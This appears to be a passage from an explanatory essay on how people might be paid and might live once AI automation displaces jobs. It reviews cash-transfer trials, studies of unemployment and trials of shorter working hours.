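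### Countries without AI companies

Hertz asks who would pay to support people in the many countries without leading AI companies, where jobs could disappear while the profits went to California, Seattle or Shenzhen. A sovereign wealth fund in Washington would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost their job to an American AI model. Altman's fund would pay American adults, Sanders's would pay Americans, and Musk's cheques would come from the US Treasury.

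These countries can tax what AI companies sell to their residents, even if they can't tax the companies' worldwide profits. Britain already charges large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their revenue from British users. The tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, or roughly £12 a person. But such taxes depend on American tolerance. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

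Rich countries can also buy shares. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians gain when American technology companies do well. Kenya or Bangladesh could not copy this without savings to invest. They might benefit greatly from cheap AI doctors and tutors, but many of their people would still need an income to buy food. Social protection of any kind covers only 52% of the world's population.

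Hertz suggests an International AI Dividend Fund, which would collect a modest levy on the profits or compute use of the largest AI and cloud companies and pay the countries that automation hit hardest. The fund would be tiny at today's scale, since even a 20% levy on the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic would come to about $3 a year for each person in the world. If AI companies became large enough for the levy to matter, American voters would have to agree to send some of the money abroad at a time when many of them might have lost their jobs.

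## How people live when income does not depend on a job

Even if governments funded an income for everyone, people might not live well on it. Post-work writers think most of us would be better off without jobs, because jobs crowd out more worthwhile ways to spend a life. Their critics think a job provides structure, status and company that cash can't replace.

In *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988), the philosopher André Gorz wanted automation to shorten everyone's paid hours and leave more room for activities people choose for their own sake. Kathi Weeks argues in *The Problem with Work* (2011) that treating paid work as a moral duty makes it hard even to imagine organising life any other way. She calls for a basic income and a shorter week with no cut in pay. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams go further and make full automation a political demand.

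Some writers do not think an income is enough. Until he changed his mind in the 1990s, Gorz opposed paying people who did no work, because he thought people became full members of society by doing a share of its work. John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most jobs are bad for people and getting worse, but he worries that machines will also take over achievements outside work, such as scientific discoveries. He suggests that people could find purpose in games and virtual worlds, which is close to Amodei's hope about chess.

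The social psychologist Marie Jahoda made the best-known case for the other side. As Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues explain in *A shorter working week for everyone*, she argued that a job gives people a timetable, contact with others, a shared purpose, an identity and a reason to be active, as well as a wage. The psychologist David Fryer replied that losing these things can't fully explain why unemployment is so harmful, because people also suffer from losing control over their lives. A secure income could give people back some of that control, but not a timetable or colleagues.

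### What people did with unconditional cash

OpenResearch, which Altman backed, studied one of the most generous American cash trials. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 at recruitment and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment added about 40%.

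*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) used earnings records, surveys and time diaries to compare people who received a guaranteed income with a control group. The payments made recipients 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job and reduced their work by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less.

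Average working time fell by an hour or two a week, mostly because more people had no job at all. If four people in 100 give up a 40-hour job, for example, average hours across the group fall by 1.6 a week. So a few people probably gained a great deal of free time, while most gained little or none.

On average, the extra time went mainly to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time people spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. Recipients did not find better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise. Opponents of cash payments may see this as money spent on idleness, but post-work writers consider more leisure a main aim of a future without jobs.

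The wellbeing results are less encouraging for post-work writers. Recipients reported higher wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but not in the second or third. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that stress and food security also improved a lot, but only briefly. People may have got used to the money, or it may have mattered more during the pandemic. The trial tested a supplement to wages rather than a replacement for them, because $1,000 a month was not enough for most recipients to live on.

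Other American trials look better for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 122 pilots. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further, concluding from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. But the group campaigns for such payments, and its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies without random assignment.

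Surveys can also miss job losses. In the OpenResearch trial, survey answers showed employment falling by 2.2 percentage points, while the records employers send to state governments showed a fall of 6.6 points. Those records leave out gig work and most self-employment, but the surveys showed no sign that recipients had moved into either. The 3.9-point estimate combines both sources. A small pilot that relied on surveys could easily miss a fall of that size.

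### Finland's payment without conditions

Finland mainly tested the effect of removing conditions from unemployment benefits, rather than of giving people more money. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they looked for work or found it. The payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so people who stayed unemployed were no richer. But those who took a job at €2,000 a month kept about €460 more of their monthly pay than they would have under the old rules.

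*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that recipients worked 1.5 days more in the first year than the control group, which averaged 49 days. This difference could easily be due to chance. In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more, but the government had just tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, which affected the two groups differently. Recipients also kept using employment services at a high rate although they no longer had to, partly because people received extra money for joining training and work programmes.

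*Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, 2020) found that recipients were more satisfied with their lives and reported less depression and loneliness than the control group. This would support Fryer, since most recipients had gained more control over their lives but little extra money. However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey. If contented recipients were more likely to reply, the survey overstates the benefit.

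Researchers also interviewed 81 recipients. Some had taken up voluntary work or cared for relatives, but those who did more were mostly people who had already been active. The payment did not seem to solve the problems of people who had been struggling before it started.

### Payments that last

Alaska's yearly dividend is a better test of a lasting payment, because nearly every resident has received it for decades. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the employment rate, but the share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

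Jones and Marinescu estimate from research on lottery winners that Alaska's dividend should have lowered the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. No such drop occurred, and they think this is because Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs in places like shops and restaurants. If they are right, Alaska is a poor guide to a post-work economy, where machines would serve the extra customers. The dividend is also too small for most people to live on, at about $3,900 a year for an average family.

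In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners immediately reduced their earnings by a modest amount, and that the reduction lasted. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger response among winners in the United States.

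| Study | Who received the money | Fall in earnings per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues | Swedish lottery winners | 17 cents at age 20, 4 cents at age 60 |
| Vivalt and colleagues | Low-income American households | 29 cents |
| Golosov and colleagues | Households of American lottery winners | 50 cents |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Swedish ones come from a model of a whole lifetime, but they give a rough idea of what a universal payment might do. Suppose someone who earns $40,000 a year starts to receive a basic income of $16,000. If she earned 17 cents less for each dollar she received, her earnings would fall by 7%. If she earned 50 cents less, they would fall by 20%. With a basic income of $60,000, the fall would be 26% or 75%. Nobody has tested a universal payment that large, so the last two figures are little more than guesses, but they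 suggest that many people would treat work as optional if they could afford to.

If a government paid people an income that did not depend on a job while it still needed them to drive buses and nurse patients, it would run short of workers and tax revenue. If machines already did that work, the economy would lose very little when people stayed at home.

### What happens to people who lose their work

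The classic study of a community without work is of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books after the closure, although they had far more time to read. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day, while women, who still had housework and children, kept more of their routine. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, quote a woman who missed the factory for more than the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

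But the villagers had also become very poor, and worry about feeding their children could have kept men from reading. We therefore can't tell from Marienthal how much of the harm came from losing work and how much from losing income.

Kamerāde and colleagues report that unemployed people have worse mental health on average than people with jobs, across many countries and decades. This is partly because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but unemployment also makes mental health worse. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline comes from losing income.

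Part of the harm of unemployment probably comes from being expected to work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, but as pensioners they no longer fell short of what other people expected. A pension may also feel more secure than unemployment benefit, so expectations may not explain the whole improvement. The finding is still encouraging for post-work writers, because in a society without jobs nobody would look down on people for not having one.

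### Paid work against equal cash

Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of income by randomly dividing 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group worked as surveyors for about three days a week over two months, walking round their part of the camp four times a day to record what their neighbours were doing. Another received the same money without working, and a control group received only a small fee for answering questions.

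Work raised an index of wellbeing, which combined measures such as depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. The workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. After the two months, about two thirds of them were willing to work another week without pay. Most of those willing preferred the unpaid work to an easier activity that paid about $2.50, as much as the average participant had in savings.

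The study by Hussam and colleagues is the best evidence that cash can't replace everything a job provides, but it supports only part of Jahoda's account. Workers felt more valuable to their families, yet the researchers found little sign that being around other people or sharing a purpose explained the benefit of working.

The setting probably made work look better than it would in a rich post-work economy. Bangladesh does not allow the refugees to take formal jobs or move around freely, and they spent about eight waking hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle. The surveying job was also light and the employer undemanding. Someone with plenty of money, freedom to travel and friends who also had free time would have much better alternatives to a job.

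However, only 11% of the participants in the camp had worked in the previous month, so being without a job was normal and probably carried less stigma than it does elsewhere. Work still made a large difference, which should worry the optimists.

### How few hours might be enough

The refugees worked only about seven and a half hours a week. Kamerāde and colleagues found that, in Britain, working about that much can bring much of the mental-health benefit of a job. They used yearly surveys of about 85,000 people from 2009 to 2018 to compare the same people's mental health when they had no job and when they worked different hours. The table shows the gain on a 36-point scale. "Inactive" people had no job for reasons such as illness or caring for family, and were not classed as unemployed.

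| Previous situation | Up to 8 hours a week | 36 to 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Unemployed women | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Inactive men | +0.4, could be chance | +0.6, could be chance |
| Inactive women | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Working one day a week seems to bring women most or all of the benefit of a full-time job. It brings unemployed men about 60% of that benefit, but this estimate is very uncertain, and the true gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0 points. The effect on life satisfaction is less clear. Men's rose even with very short hours, while women's rose significantly only when they worked 20 to 24 hours.

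People may also start work because they already feel better, which would make short hours look more helpful than they are. Kamerāde and colleagues checked for this and found that earlier mental health mostly did not predict later hours. They conclude that sharing the remaining work would be better for people's health than paying some people not to work, and mention Keynes's 15-hour week as a possibility.

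Employers would need some useful work left to share. If machines did everything better, a one-day job might exist only to keep someone occupied, and the worker might know it. The surveying job in the refugee camp existed only because of the experiment and still helped the people who did it, but they may have thought the results were useful. Researchers would need to test whether a job still helps when people know that nobody needs it done.

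Shorter hours seem to be good for people who have full-time jobs. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* describes a 2025 study of 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. The companies spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, then gave employees a four-day week at full pay. After six months, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health. Their wellbeing was still high after a year, and more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

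*Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that employees worked only about five hours less a week on average. Dolan adds that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do their work accounted for much of the improvement. The results probably overstate what most companies could expect, because the participating companies volunteered and employees who wanted to keep their day off had a reason to give favourable answers. The study included 12 comparison companies but did not randomly assign which companies cut their hours.

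Iceland's trials lasted longer and covered a wide range of workplaces, including schools and hospitals. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such studies, reports that about 2,500 Icelandic workers went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36, and had less stress and more time for their families. That supports the post-work writers' complaint that full-time jobs crowd out other things. But these workers kept their jobs, colleagues and full wages, so the trials don't show how people live without a job.

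### Why none of this is a post-work society

The cash trials probably understate how many people would stop working if a payment were permanent and large enough to live on. Someone who leaves her job during a three-year trial has to find another one afterwards, perhaps with a gap on her CV. People might also treat a short trial as a rare chance for time off, which would make the trials overstate the effect. But in the OpenResearch trial, the fall in employment grew over time and seemed to shrink only towards the end, when recipients were doing more to find work. This suggests that the end date discouraged people from giving up work.

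Trials also reach very few people. If you stop working while all your friends have jobs, you have nobody to go fishing with on a Tuesday, and people at parties still ask what you do. Both make free time less attractive than it would be if everyone had it. A small trial therefore underestimates how many people would give up work in a post-work economy, and probably how much they would enjoy it.

Studies of unemployment are likely to exaggerate the harm of life without a job, because unemployed people are poorer than before and often feel ashamed. Musk's universal high income would remove the poverty, and the shame might fade once hardly anyone worked.

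Evidence from cash trials and lottery winners could instead understate the harm to people who would not choose to stop working. Both groups could decide whether to keep working, and those who loved their jobs mostly stayed. If machines took over a surgeon's work, she would have no such choice, and a generous cheque would not replace the work she was good at.

We know least about people who grow up without expecting to need a job. Everyone in the OpenResearch trial, which made payments for three years, had gone to school, made friends and formed ambitions in a country where most adults work. Later generations might find a life without work natural, or they might miss having a reason to learn anything difficult, but no trial has lasted long enough to show which.
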